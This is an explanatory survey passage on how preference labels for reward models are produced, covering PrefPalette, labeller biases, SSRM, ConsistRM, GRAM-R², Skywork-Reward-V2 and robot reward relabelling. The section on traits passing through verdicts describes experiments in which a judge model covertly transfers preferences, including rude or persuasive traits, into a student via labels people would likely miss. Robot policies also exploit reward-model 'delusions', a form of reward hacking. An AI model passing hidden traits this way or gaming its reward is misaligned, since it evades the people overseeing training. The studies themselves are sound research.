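The instruction to GPT-3.5-Turbo to ignore other perspectives is hard to follow. Supportive comments, for instance, also tend to be polite and long, so a labeller judging supportiveness may also reward politeness and length. In *PrefPalette*, Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025) have a large model, Llama 3 405B, rewrite comments instead of judging them. The model rewrites a Reddit comment at five levels of one attribute, such as supportiveness, while keeping its meaning and other attributes unchanged.

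The instruction determines the label, so the version written for level 4 counts as more supportive than the version written for level 2. Any two of the five versions form a training pair, and a small scorer for the attribute learns from these pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss.

Pairs of rewrites that differ only in supportiveness should isolate that attribute better than ratings would. A scorer trained on rated natural comments could predict most ratings from politeness and length, but those cues don't distinguish the two rewrites in a pair, so the scorer has to learn supportiveness itself. Using pairs also avoids the need to define what a 3 out of 5 means, and the large model can generate examples at levels of supportiveness that are rare in real comments.

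PrefPalette used 19 attributes. Nine cover style and manners, such as formality, sarcasm and empathy, and ten are values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, such as security and tradition. For each attribute, it took 100 comments from each of 680 Reddit communities, which gave 340,000 rewrites and 680,000 pairs. It then trained a one-billion-parameter scorer for each attribute.

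The rewrites do not fully isolate the attribute. In the paper's example for supportiveness, the least supportive version has 57 words, the neutral version 18 and the most supportive 49. The neutral version also leaves out the remark that the original post was a joke. A scorer trained on such pairs could partly learn to recognise length and emotional intensity.

On rewrites held out from training, the scorers identified the rewrite with the higher level in 98.4% to 100% of pairs. This mainly shows that they learned how Llama 3 405B writes at each level. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly validate the attribute dimensions with human annotations, so the scorers' accuracy on ordinary comments is unknown.

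They then used the scorers to help predict which of two comments got more net upvotes in a community. The preferences in PrefPalette therefore come from people, and models label only the attributes. The main model reads the post and the comment, and a small network sets how much weight each scorer's internal state gets. During training, the team removed the scorers' input more and more often, up to 80% of the time, so that the finished model could work without them.

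| Method | Average accuracy over 45 communities (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 57.9 |
| Standard reward model trained on votes | 80.9 |
| The same with information about time | 83.7 |
| With attribute scores added as text | 84.0 |
| PrefPalette | 84.9 |

The paper's headline figure is a 46.6% improvement over GPT-4o, which is the relative difference between accuracies of 57.9% and 84.9%. But GPT-4o had not been trained on any votes, so most of that gap comes from the human data from each community. PrefPalette scored 83.7% without any attributes, so the attributes added 1.2 points. They helped more in some communities, raising accuracy on r/humor from 87.3% to 91.4%. Adding the scores as text gained only 0.3 points over the model with time information, which suggests that the scorers' internal states contain useful information beyond the attribute itself.

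The weights are plausible for each community. For example, verbosity has a high weight on r/AskHistorians, where moderators and readers expect thorough answers. The human check of these weights is less convincing. Annotators rated 100 pairs of r/AskHistorians comments on three attributes. Ratings of stimulation, which PrefPalette had weighted highly, correlated with preference at 0.10, while ratings of security and power, which had low weights, correlated at −0.04 and −0.06. With 100 pairs, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

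### GPT-4's ratings against human ones

The method behind PrefPalette suits attributes that a writer can turn up or down. For correctness or overall quality, developers have mostly asked a model for ratings. The ratings-only baselines that Zhang and colleagues trained for comparison with SMORM allow a rough test of such ratings, since some learned from GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback and others from the human ones in HelpSteer2. The breakdown by category shows more than the averages do:

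| Starting model | Ratings | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning | RewardBench average | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | GPT-4, 240,000 | 64.2 | 50.0 | 46.1 | 42.3 | 50.6 | 50.2 |
| Gemma 2B | Human, 20,000 | 84.1 | 39.0 | 57.4 | 42.6 | 55.8 | 51.8 |
| Mistral 7B | GPT-4, 240,000 | 95.5 | 65.1 | 68.6 | 75.9 | 76.3 | 57.2 |
| Mistral 7B | Human, 20,000 | 71.8 | 60.1 | 54.3 | 78.0 | 66.0 | 52.0 |

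With Gemma 2B, the reward model trained on human ratings beat the one trained on GPT-4's ratings on both benchmarks, with a twelfth of the data. With Mistral 7B the order reversed, and the model trained on GPT-4's ratings led by 10.3 points on RewardBench. The Gemma result therefore does not show that human labels are worth many times as much as GPT-4's. Both Gemma reward models were also poor, and the one trained on GPT-4's ratings did no better than chance in three of the four categories.

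Neither result isolates the effect of the labels, because the two datasets also differ in size, prompts, the models that wrote the answers and the attributes rated. Zhang and colleagues describe ratings from language models as low in quality and human ratings as hard to scale. Their results are consistent with that description but don't show how many GPT-4 ratings would match one human rating. Measuring that would require people and a language model to rate the same answers.

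### Biases that could come from the labeller

Averaging labels doesn't remove a labeller's systematic preferences. Several such preferences are common among reward models, though most studies can't show whether a language-model labeller caused them.

The best-known biases are toward formatting and length. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models and language-model judges preferred structured responses, such as lists, 89.5% of the time and verbose ones 60.1% of the time. It linked such biases to features of the training data of popular reward models. But it also cites earlier work on annotators' stylistic preferences, so human labels can introduce the same biases.

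Reward models may also favour machine-written text. *StoryAlign* (2026) tested existing reward models on pairs of stories. The models were significantly less accurate when a person had written the better story and a language model the worse one than when language models had written both. The paper suggests that this may be because language models prefer text like their own. Training a reward model with human-written stories among the preferred examples reduced the problem.

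A labeller might favour its own text. *Preference Leakage* (2025) studies judges that assess student models trained on data from the same judge, and defines a score for how much each judge favours its related student.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) provides evidence against simple self-preference. Language models made selections in a storytelling task that removed differences in writing style. Most judges gave their own selections higher average scores, but the effect disappeared after accounting for the quality of the selections and how harshly each judge scored. Telling a judge who had made a selection changed its scores, whether or not the information was true. Most often, scores rose for selections labelled as the judge's own and fell for those labelled as another's. Developers can avoid this effect by hiding authorship from the labeller. The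 experiment can't rule out self-preference based on style, because the task removed those differences.

Other biases come from the base model rather than the labels. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) trained reward models from different base models while controlling for the source and amount of preference data. The reward models still differed in the values they favoured, and the paper traced these differences to the underlying Llama and Gemma models. Replacing a biased labeller would not remove them.

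### Traits that pass through the verdicts alone

The clearest evidence that a labeller's preferences can spread comes from two experiments that gave the labeller an unusual preference on purpose. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, had a Qwen 2.5 7B student write five continuations of a number sequence. The judge was another copy of the same model with an instruction that it loved cats, lions or pandas. The team scored each continuation c by how much more probable that instruction made it:

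$$\Delta s(c)=\log P_{animal}(c)-\log P_{neutral}(c)$$

The team paired the highest- and lowest-scoring continuations and trained the student directly on thousands of these preference pairs, none of which mentioned animals. When later asked for its favourite animal, the student was more likely than a control to name the judge's favourite. Reversing the labels made this less likely. The effect was uneven and weakest for pandas. The setup is also unusual because subtracting the neutral score removes everything from the labels except the planted preference.

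In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) left the judge's ordinary preferences in place. Student models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters wrote lists of numbers or invented words and were trained with GRPO, using the probability that a judge assigned to each list as the reward. The team compared students whose judges had different favourite animals. In 17 of 48 experiments, the student's preference shifted measurably toward its judge's animal. The shift was small, typically changing the relative probability of the two animals' names by a factor of about 1.07.

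The mechanism was partly visible. Judges gave higher scores to invented words that shared letters with their animal's name, and in the number lists they favoured larger or smaller numbers depending on the animal. A person checking the labels for bias would probably miss these patterns. The transfer stopped when the team removed only the part of the reward in which the two judges differed.

Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family than the student, though they could have missed small effects. Choosing a labeller from another family may therefore be an easy precaution. Constitutional AI instead used Anthropic's own models as both labeller and student. Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers, and found that the student's answers could take on these traits.

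Neither experiment included a separate reward model. A reward model trained on the judge's labels might make errors that obscure such faint patterns, or it might learn them like any other regularity. A small sample of human labels can help correct biases that people recognise, but human labellers would find these patterns hard to see.

### The case that model-made labels are good enough

Bai and colleagues tested labellers on 438 comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They wrote 217 of these to be harder, mostly with subtle questions of harm. They compared reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels with language models that had no such training and just chose between (A) and (B). The language models improved with size, and reasoning step by step helped the larger ones considerably. At 52 billion parameters, their performance approached that of the reward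 models, and the team expected larger language models to match it. Today's labellers are far more capable than those of 2022, so that expectation seems reasonable. But Anthropic's researchers wrote the questions and decided the answers, so the test measured agreement with them rather than with a broader public.

Consistency is another argument for language models. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) calls their feedback highly scalable and generally more consistent than people's. It recommends models for well-defined tasks and people for values and subtle context. Constitutional AI is a partial exception, since model-made labels worked well there for harmlessness, which is a question of values. The drawback of consistency is that a single labeller repeats its taste in every label, whereas the different tastes of twenty people partly cancel out.

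A more direct test compares assistants trained on the two kinds of labels for the same data. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) did this for HH-RLHF, with labels from a probe, a small classifier that takes a language model's internal states as input. Four people compared the resulting assistants with ones trained on 50,000 original labels. They preferred the assistant trained on the probe's labels when the training method was IPO, but the one trained on the original labels when it was DPO, which is more sensitive to wrong labels. They judged only 250 pairs of answers across three setups, which is too few to settle the question. A probe may also make different mistakes from a language model that follows written instructions.

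## Extending a small labelled set with a reward model's labels: SSRM and Skywork-Reward-V2

A developer with a few human labels can train a reward model on them, use it to label the rest of the data, and then train the model on its own labels. This method, called self-training, needs no outside labeller. The pseudo-labels add no human judgment to the original labels, so any gain must come mainly from which pseudo-labels the developer keeps and from the wider range of answers they cover.

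### SSRM's training loop

He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, call their version SSRM. Their reward model reads a prompt x and two answers, a₁ and a₂, and outputs a probability for A (the first is better) and for B (the second is better). The loop has four steps:

1. Train the model on the human-labelled pairs.
2. Let it label every other pair with its more probable verdict, as a hard label.
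3. Keep only the labels whose confidence is at least 0.8.
4. Train a new model on the human labels plus the kept ones, and return to step 2.

The confidence is the probability of the verdict itself:

$$c(x,a_1,a_2)=\max_{y\in\{A,B\}} \pi(y\mid x,a_1,a_2)$$

Suppose two answers give different dates for a treaty, and the model gives answer A a 0.86 probability of being better than answer B. With a confidence threshold of 0.8, the pair enters the training set with A labelled as better, and it has the same weight as a human-labelled pair. If the probability were 0.63, the pair would stay out. After another round of training, the model might give A a probability of 0.83, which would admit the pair, or it might come to prefer B. For a Bradley-Terry model, a threshold of 0.8 would correspond to a score difference of about 1.4.

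Each round starts from the original language model, because He and colleagues expected a model trained repeatedly on the same data to overfit. Only the labels carry over from one round to the next. The team also reselects which labels to keep each round, so a pair drops out if the model's confidence in its label falls.

Without the threshold, the loop would not improve the model, because a student that fits all of its teacher's labels only reproduces the teacher. When the developer leaves out a pair that the teacher labelled with 0.55 confidence, the student can learn from the confident pairs to judge that pair differently. In practice a student never copies its teacher perfectly, so keeping every pair might still help or hurt a little.

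### How close SSRM came to full supervision

The team took 700,000 labelled pairs from eight public datasets and hid most of the labels. The table gives scores on RewardBench.

| Training | Gemma 2B | Llama-3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3 | 52.0 |
| Human labels only (175,000 for Gemma, 43,750 for Llama) | 52.4 | 68.8 |
| SSRM, round 1 | 55.3 | 79.0 |
| SSRM, round 2 | 62.2 | 82.8 |
| SSRM, round 3 | 62.5 | 84.2 |
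| All 700,000 human labels | 65.8 | 86.2 |

With self-training and a sixteenth of the human labels, Llama closed 88% of the gap between training on those labels alone and training on all of them. Gemma, with a quarter of the labels, closed 76%. Llama scored 83.7 when trained on 175,000 human labels without self-training, so self-training helped about as much as another 131,000 human labels. But the remaining 525,000 labels added only 2.5 points, which means that full supervision was not a very demanding target on this benchmark.

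Gemma's accuracy in some categories changed sharply in ways the averages don't show. On reasoning, it fell from 51.6% to 41.4% in the first round and then rose to 68.1% in the second. On difficult chat questions, it was 50.0% before any training, 36.0% after training on human labels and 35.7% after SSRM. Training on all 700,000 labels gave 37.5%. He and colleagues attribute the drop to answer length, since the ordinary chat questions tend to reward long answers and the difficult ones short answers. The small model learned the preference for long answers from its human labels, and self-training did not remove it.

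The better reward model also produced a somewhat better assistant. The team labelled the same pairs with two Gemma reward models, one trained with SSRM and the other on human labels only, then trained an assistant on each set of labels. The assistant trained on the SSRM model's labels scored 2.29 out of 10 on MT-Bench, compared with 1.76 for the other.

### When the model is confident and wrong

A confidence threshold removes labels the model is unsure of, so it can discard correct labels and keep wrong ones. Suppose the human labels happened to favour answers with exact dates, and the model learned to treat any date as a sign of accuracy. It prefers an answer with an invented date with 0.85 confidence, and the pair enters the training set as though a person had checked it. The next model trains on many such pairs and prefers similar answers with 0.95 confidence. Pairs that previously had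 0.7 confidence now pass the threshold too, so each round adds more labels with the same error.

Wrong labels can outnumber the human ones. If a developer with 4,000 labelled pairs adds 50,000 pseudo-labels and 90% of them are correct, the training set has 5,000 wrong labels. He et al. acknowledge this danger, especially when the first model has learned from very few labels, but expect the threshold to reduce it substantially. Their Gemma model became better calibrated over three rounds, meaning its probabilities matched its accuracy more closely. Better calibration makes a threshold more useful on average, but a well-calibrated model can still be confidently wrong about a particular kind of answer.

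Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, check whether the model keeps reaching the same verdict as training goes on. Their reward model is generative. At each visit to a pair, it writes eight judgments, and each verdict y_j counts as −1 for the first answer or +1 for the second. The team adds the average of these votes to the average of the pair's earlier pseudo-labels, stored in a list E, and takes the sign:

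$$\hat y=\operatorname{sgn}\Big(\frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8} y_j+\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{\hat y'\in E}\hat y'\Big)$$

If five of the eight judgments favour the first answer and the earlier labels were +1, +1 and −1, the current average is −0.25 and the average of the earlier labels is +0.33. Their sum is positive, so the second answer gets the label despite the current majority. In reinforcement learning, judgments that match the label receive a reward of 1 and the others receive −1. If the sum is zero, the pair gives no reward. Matching judgments whose critiques most resemble the others receive a small bonus.

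ConsistRM raised Qwen3-8B's average score on five benchmarks from 70.9 to 73.5. Reinforcement learning on human labels reached 72.5, and a method that used only the current majority reached 71.7. Without the earlier labels, ConsistRM scored 70.4, below the untrained model. During a full run, the share of correct pseudo-labels rose from 80% to 92%.

ConsistRM's lead over the model trained on human labels depends on its bonus for similar critiques. Without the bonus, it scored 72.2, slightly below that model, and Liang and colleagues didn't try the bonus with human labels. They describe the method as free of human annotation, but they used human labels to choose the training pairs, dropping those the model already judged correctly in all eight attempts.

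Agreement over time helps correct errors that come and go. An error that the model makes from the start is harder to remove. If all earlier labels agree, a unanimous vote the other way only brings the sum to zero. Reversing the label takes a second unanimous vote, and the model goes through the data only four times. Still, the errors left in this experiment seem to have done little damage. They affected about 9.5% of the labels late in training, and removing them changed the average only from 73.5 to 73.3.

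### Adding reasons to the labels

A generative reward model can also learn from an explanation of each verdict, which most preference datasets lack. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *GRAM-R²*, trained a separate model to write the missing explanations. It learned from 40,500 pairs with human-written feedback, and its input includes the verdict, so it only has to justify a choice that someone has already made. For each pair it writes several explanations z, which the team ranks by

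$$\text{Score}=-\frac{\log P(z\mid \text{pair, verdict})}{\log P(z)}$$

Suppose an explanation specific to the pair and a generic one both have a log-probability of −60 given the pair. Without the pair, the specific explanation has a log-probability of −150 and the generic one has −75. Their scores are −0.4 and −0.8 respectively, so the specific explanation scores higher.

The team first used this model to add explanations to a million labelled pairs and trained the reward model on them. They then ran three rounds of self-training, each with 500,000 new pairs from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The reward model judged each pair several times, and the team took the majority verdict as the label. They dropped labels below a confidence threshold and had the explaining model write a justification for each remaining one. Finally, they trained the reward model on the 40,500 pairs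 with human feedback.

GRAM-R², built on Llama 3.1 8B, scored 85.7 on RM-Bench, compared with 79.2 for a generative reward model trained on the same labelled pairs and 76.0 for a scalar one. Some of that gain may come from the explanations and not from the unlabelled pairs. In another test, GRAM-R² was fine-tuned on 1,000 labelled pairs about science and engineering and beat a new model trained on the same pairs by 17.1 points. This test resembles the situation of a developer with a scarce objective, but GRAM-R² had an advantage because the pairs came from HelpSteer3, the dataset that had also supplied the human feedback.

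A model trained to explain whatever verdict it receives will also justify a wrong one, and the reward model then learns a plausible argument for the mistake. The majority vote and the threshold have to filter out wrong verdicts before the reward model trains on them.

### People guide the language models: Skywork-Reward-V2's first stage

SSRM collects its human labels once, at the start. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) kept people involved for eight rounds and directed them to cases where the reward model was failing. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Each pair already had a label, usually from a model and often of doubtful quality, so the task was to check existing labels.

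The first stage covers about a million pairs. Language models write notes on each one, including its topic, how objective the choice is and a guideline for judging it. Annotators then verify a portion of the pairs. They must use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code, but the final judgment is theirs. The resulting "gold" labels serve to test the reward model, and labels from language models, called "silver", serve to train it. Each round goes as follows:

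1. The team trains a reward model on the silver labels and tests it on the gold ones.
2. For each gold pair it retrieves similar unchecked pairs, and more of them where the model did badly. If p is the probability that the model gave to the human verdict, the number is 8 when p is at most 0.5 and otherwise 8(1 − p), rounded up. A pair at 0.6 brings in four others, and a pair at 0.9 brings in one.
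3. Several language models label the retrieved pairs, with up to eight similar gold pairs in their instructions as examples. Each model votes several times, and the team merges the votes.

Fewer than 20 annotators did the human labelling over about nine months, at $0.10 to $0.70 a pair. The paper reports fewer than 500,000 human-verified pairs, but its stated pace of 2,000 to 3,000 a week would give roughly 100,000.

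To test the labellers, the team had the gold pairs labelled again in different ways and measured agreement with the original gold labels.

| Labeller | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models to help them | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar gold pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

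The figures in the last row are probably somewhat too high, because the examples came from the same gold set as the correct answers. Still, unaided people did worse than the combination.

### The agreement rule

In the second stage, two reward models and the language models check the tens of millions of remaining pairs without any human labelling. One reward model is the best from the first stage, and the other, the gold reward model, was trained only on human-verified pairs.

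Liu and colleagues describe two filters. In one, a pair stays as it is if the best reward model gives its existing label a probability above 0.5, and otherwise the language models decide, again with gold examples. The stricter filter adds the gold reward model. With G, R and L standing for agreement with the existing label by the gold reward model, the best reward model and the language models, the rule is

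$$\text{keep the pair} \iff G \wedge (R \vee L)$$

The pair passes only if the gold model agrees and at least one of the other two does too. When both reward models agree, the language models aren't needed, which saves most of the cost. About 5 million pairs passed this filter without any new labelling. In total, the team kept 26 million of the 40 million pairs. For an experimental model, it also added pairs from the 14 million discarded ones, with their labels reversed.

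Skywork-Reward-V2's cut-off of 0.5 doesn't require a reward model to be confident, as SSRM's threshold of 0.8 does, so the reliability of its labels has to come from using several checkers. Human reviewers of random samples agreed with 86% of the labels that both reward models had approved and 92% of those both had reversed. When the best reward model was used alone, they agreed with 78% and 79%, respectively.

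### Results by model size

The final models are standard scalar reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on the 26 million pairs. The second column covers a RewardBench 2 category that tests factual accuracy, and the third covers the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more attractive style.

| Starting model | Factual accuracy | Attractive but worse answers | Average of seven benchmarks |
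|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 58.2 | 54.8 | 70.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 60.9 | 57.8 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 65.8 | 59.7 | 75.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 76.2 | 67.8 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 77.3 | 67.9 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 79.8 | 70.1 | 79.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.6 | 86.5 | 85.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with reversed pairs | 87.9 | 93.5 | 88.6 |
| Best earlier open model (70B) | 74.1 | 54.0 | 73.8 |

The 1.7B model has a higher average than the earlier 70B model. The starting model also matters a lot. With the same data, Llama 3.1 8B scores 6.5 points higher than Qwen3 8B.

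The language models that did the labelling were much larger than the 8B model trained partly on their labels, but they averaged almost the same score, 86.0, when the team combined their votes. They did better than the 8B model on benchmarks where answers are objectively right or wrong, scoring 89.6 against 83.4 on one such benchmark, and worse on most of the others.

A Llama 3.1 8B assistant trained by reinforcement learning averaged 40.9 on four tests when the 8B reward model supplied the reward, compared with 34.4 when Skywork's earlier 27B model did.

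### Human verification or scale

Liu and colleagues found that the quantity of data, forty million pairs, did not by itself explain the results. In an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million unchecked pairs brought no improvement over the first small set, while a model trained on 290,000 checked pairs beat the earlier 70B model.

They then repeated the first stage without human labels or gold examples, so only the language models and the best reward model checked the pairs. The table shows benchmark averages after eight rounds.

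| Checking | Keep approved pairs only | Also reverse rejected pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.2 | – |
| Models only | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Models guided by human labels | 79.0 | 83.0 |

Human guidance added 4.8 points when the team only removed pairs and 8.5 when it also reversed the labels of the rejected pairs. Reversing a label helps only if the label was wrong, and without human guidance the models apparently could not identify wrong labels reliably enough. Liu and colleagues didn't repeat the second stage without human guidance, so the comparison extends only to about a million pairs.

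The models-only run gained about 3 points over eight rounds, far less than the 15 that Llama gained in SSRM. These gains are hard to compare because the benchmarks differ and SSRM started from a much weaker reward model, which left more room for improvement.

The gain from human checking also depended on the information and tools annotators had. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the reward model's average by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points with notes from language models and 3.2 with search engines and the other tools. Each kind of checking used a different group of pairs, and reward models trained on these groups before the checking had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain may be chance.

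Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained the same kind of reward model separately on existing datasets. The model trained on UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 rated, averaged 68.8, and the one trained on HelpSteer3, which people labelled, averaged 68.2. The model trained on 100,000 human votes from a public comparison site averaged only 61.7, although it was the best at predicting other votes from that site. The datasets differ in size and content, but the results show that human labels don't guarantee a better reward model.

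### Errors that every labeller shares

Agreement between two checkers is useful evidence only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose 30 of 100 pairs have the wrong label, and we keep a pair if both checkers agree with its label. The first checker is wrong on 15% of pairs and the second on 20%.

| Overlap of errors | Wrong labels kept | Share of kept labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
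| The two checkers err independently | 0.9 | 2% |
| The second makes all of the first's errors and some others | 4.5 | 7% |
| The same, and the first's errors all fall on wrongly labelled pairs | 15 | about 18% |

In the second case, the second checker catches nothing the first missed. In the third, the original labeller has the same blind spot as both checkers, and half of the wrong labels remain.

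Liu and colleagues found something like the second case when they tried the filter with two of their older reward models. People agreed with 69% of the labels kept by one and 72% of those kept by the other. Requiring both models to agree gave 71%, no better than the stronger model alone. Adding the best reward model to the gold one raised agreement on kept pairs only from 84% to 86%.

The final checkers could make the same errors for several reasons. One reward model was trained on the gold pairs, and the other on labels from language models that were given gold pairs as examples. Language models also wrote the annotators' guidelines, though the annotators could edit them. If a guideline rewards answers that cite sources, an annotator in a hurry may prefer an answer with an invented citation. The gold reward model then learns this preference, which also appears in the language models' examples,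 and the filter keeps every pair that fits it.

Using several language models helps if their biases differ, and at least one bias common in reward models, a preference for attractive formatting, seems to have been kept under control. When the worse answer had the more attractive style, the 8B model still chose the better one 86.5% of the time, compared with 42.1% for Skywork's earlier 27B model. For errors without a benchmark of their own, the evidence is the human review, in which people disagreed with 14% of the kept labels, though part of that may be a matter of taste. Such a review can find mistakes that only the models share, but it will miss a mistake that comes from the guidelines if the reviewers follow the same guidelines.

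## Relabelling robot experience with learned reward models

In robotics, the table of missing labels has a row for each recording and a column for each task. A recording of a robot stacking blocks also shows whether the robot lifted a block, but usually nobody has scored the recording for lifting. Robots can only make recordings in real time, so researchers have a strong reason to reuse old ones.

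For *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (2019), Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues at DeepMind kept over 400 hours of recordings of a robot arm, whether a person, a script or a trained network controlled it. For each new task, they trained a single-task reward model on a small part of this archive and used it to score the rest.

### Reward sketching

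To label a recording, an annotator moves through the video and draws a curve between 0 and 1 that shows how close the robot is to completing the task. One person can label hundreds of frames a minute this way. For a task such as stacking a green block on a red one, the team went through these steps:

1. A person steers the robot through the task several times.
2. Annotators sketch curves for some of these demonstrations and for some recordings from other tasks.
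3. A reward model learns from the curves to score single frames.
4. The reward model scores the whole archive for the new task.
5. The team trains a policy, the network that chooses the robot's movements, on the scored archive without running the robot.
6. The robot tries out the policy, and the new recordings join the archive.

Annotators agreed on which moments of a recording were better, but they used the scale differently. The reward model therefore learns mainly from comparisons. If the sketch s puts frame b more than 0.2 above frame a from the same recording, the loss is

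$$\mathcal{L}_{rank}=\max\{0,\; r(x_a)-r(x_b)+0.1\}$$

Suppose one annotator sketches rewards of 0.5 and 0.8 for two frames, and another sketches 0.3 and 0.6. Both sketches require the model to score the second frame at least 0.1 higher than the first. If the model scores them 0.55 and 0.58, the gap is 0.07 too small, so the loss is 0.07. A second loss term sets the scale of the scores, which the Bradley-Terry loss does not. Frames sketched above 0.85 count as successes and should score at least 0.9, and the others should score at most 0.7.

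Annotators sketched reward curves for 894 recordings of lifting and 1,201 of stacking, about 2% and 3% of the 37,900 in that part of the archive. The first policies often exploited "delusions", the team's term for the reward model's high scores for unwanted behaviour. To correct the pseudo-labels, annotators sketched curves for the recordings in which this happened, and the team retrained the reward model and the policy. Two or three such rounds were usually enough.

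The table gives success rates (%) on the real robot. Each figure covers ten starting positions, so a difference of 10 points may come from a single trial.

| Recordings used to train the policy | Lifting, familiar blocks | Lifting, new blocks | Stacking, familiar blocks | Stacking, new blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole archive | 80 | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| Without scripted random movements | 80 | 20 | 50 | 30 |
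| Only recordings of the task itself | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The recordings of other tasks were clearly essential. But every row used the same reward model, so the comparison shows what the extra recordings added but doesn't test whether their scores were accurate. Cabi and colleagues also didn't try giving those recordings a default reward.

### A reward of zero for everything unlabelled

In *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) tried this in simulation by giving every unlabelled step the lowest possible reward, zero, even when the robot had succeeded. In a refined version, they kept only the unlabelled steps whose expected future reward under the policy was high compared with that of the labelled steps.

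The hopper in the table is a one-legged robot, and its labelled data are 10,000 steps by an expert. The ant is a four-legged robot that must navigate a maze. The arm opens and closes doors and drawers, and its row shows the average over four tasks. Higher numbers are better throughout the table.

| Task and unlabelled data | Labelled data only | Learned rewards | Zero rewards | Zero rewards, selected steps | True rewards |
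|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random movements | 77.1 | 67.6 | 78.6 | 81.5 | 86.1 |
| Hopper, mediocre movements | 77.1 | 51.7 | 64.4 | 78.3 | 64.6 |
| Ant, medium maze | 17.2 | 0.0 | 82.7 | 82.6 | 83.1 |
| Ant, large maze | 0.7 | 0.0 | 33.1 | 47.1 | 50.2 |
| Arm, four tasks | 33.4 | 41.0 | 56.4 | 71.2 | 59.4 |

Labelling the unlabelled data with zero reward worked better than using learned rewards in every row. With learned rewards, the hopper and the ant did worse than they did without the unlabelled data. The arm's result is the most surprising, because about 60% of its unlabelled data showed the robot succeeding at the task, so zero was the wrong label for most of it.

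In the second row, zero rewards also did worse than the labelled data alone. Yu and colleagues say their method helps in this case, but their own figures contradict that. The true rewards did no better, so the damage came from the mediocre recordings rather than the zero labels.

### Why a wrong reward can help

Unlabelled recordings show the robot where its movements lead. An unlabelled walk through the maze shows that one corridor connects to another, and a few labelled steps show where the goal is, which together is enough to work out a route. *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) analyses a simplified class of problems and also finds that unlabelled data provide information about how the robot's surroundings respond but can't reduce uncertainty about the reward. Adding labels from a learned reward model doesn't remove this limit,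 because the model is trained on the same labelled steps.

Yu and colleagues express the trade-off as a lower limit on the true performance J of the new policy π, compared with the behaviour β in the combined recordings:

$$J(\pi)\;\ge\;J(\beta)-\text{reward bias}-\text{sampling error}+\text{improvement from training}$$

Sampling error arises because the robot has seen each situation only a few times. It shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so collecting a hundred times as many recordings cuts it to about a tenth. Reward bias is the harm from wrong labels. In this limit, doubling the length of the task doubles the reward bias but quadruples the sampling error, so extra data help more on long tasks, even when their labels are wrong.

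The size of the reward bias depends on how the zeros are distributed. Suppose a firm grip on a cup succeeds 80% of the time and a loose grip 40%, and each success earns a reward of 1.

| | Labelled tries | Unlabelled tries, all given 0 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix: firm grip | 10 | 90 | 0.08 |
| Same mix: loose grip | 10 | 90 | 0.04 |
| Different mix: firm grip | 10 | 90 | 0.08 |
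| Different mix: loose grip | 50 | 0 | 0.40 |

If the mix is the same for both grips, both averages are a tenth of their true values, and the firm grip still looks twice as good as the loose one. If the zeros fall only on the firm grip, the robot learns to prefer the loose one.

A learned reward model avoids this distortion but can make the worse mistake of overrating a useless movement. For example, it might give 0.9 to a hand that hovers over the cup without touching it, which can lead to reward hacking. Zero labels can underrate a good movement, but they never cause this problem. Yu and colleagues offer overrating as the reason learned rewards did so badly.

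Part of the benefit comes from imitation and depends little on the rewards. When the hopper had 10,000 labelled steps of random movement and a million unlabelled steps by an expert, giving the unlabelled steps zero reward raised its score from 9.6 to 95.9. The training method keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour, so the hopper was partly imitating the expert.

### Where zero labels fail

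Zero labels did little or harm in three kinds of case:

| Labelled data | Unlabelled data | Labelled data only | Zero rewards | Zero rewards, selected steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 10,000 mediocre steps | 1 million random steps | 28.7 | 9.9 | 33.2 |
| Hopper, 10,000 random steps | 10,000 expert steps | 9.6 | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| Arm opening a door, 152,000 varied steps | Steps from three other tasks | 14.8 | 0.0 | 30.0 |

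In the first case, the unlabelled steps were poor and the labelled ones covered many situations. In the second, there were too few unlabelled steps to make up for the bias, although true rewards would have raised the score to 71.9. In the third, the labelled data were plentiful and varied. Selecting steps fixed the problem in the first and third cases but not in the second.

Learned rewards also did clearly better on one of the arm's four tasks, closing a door. The success rate was 99.3% with learned rewards, 12.3% with zero rewards and 54.0% with selected steps. About 99% of the unlabelled data for this task showed a success, so a reward model could be nearly right by scoring everything highly.

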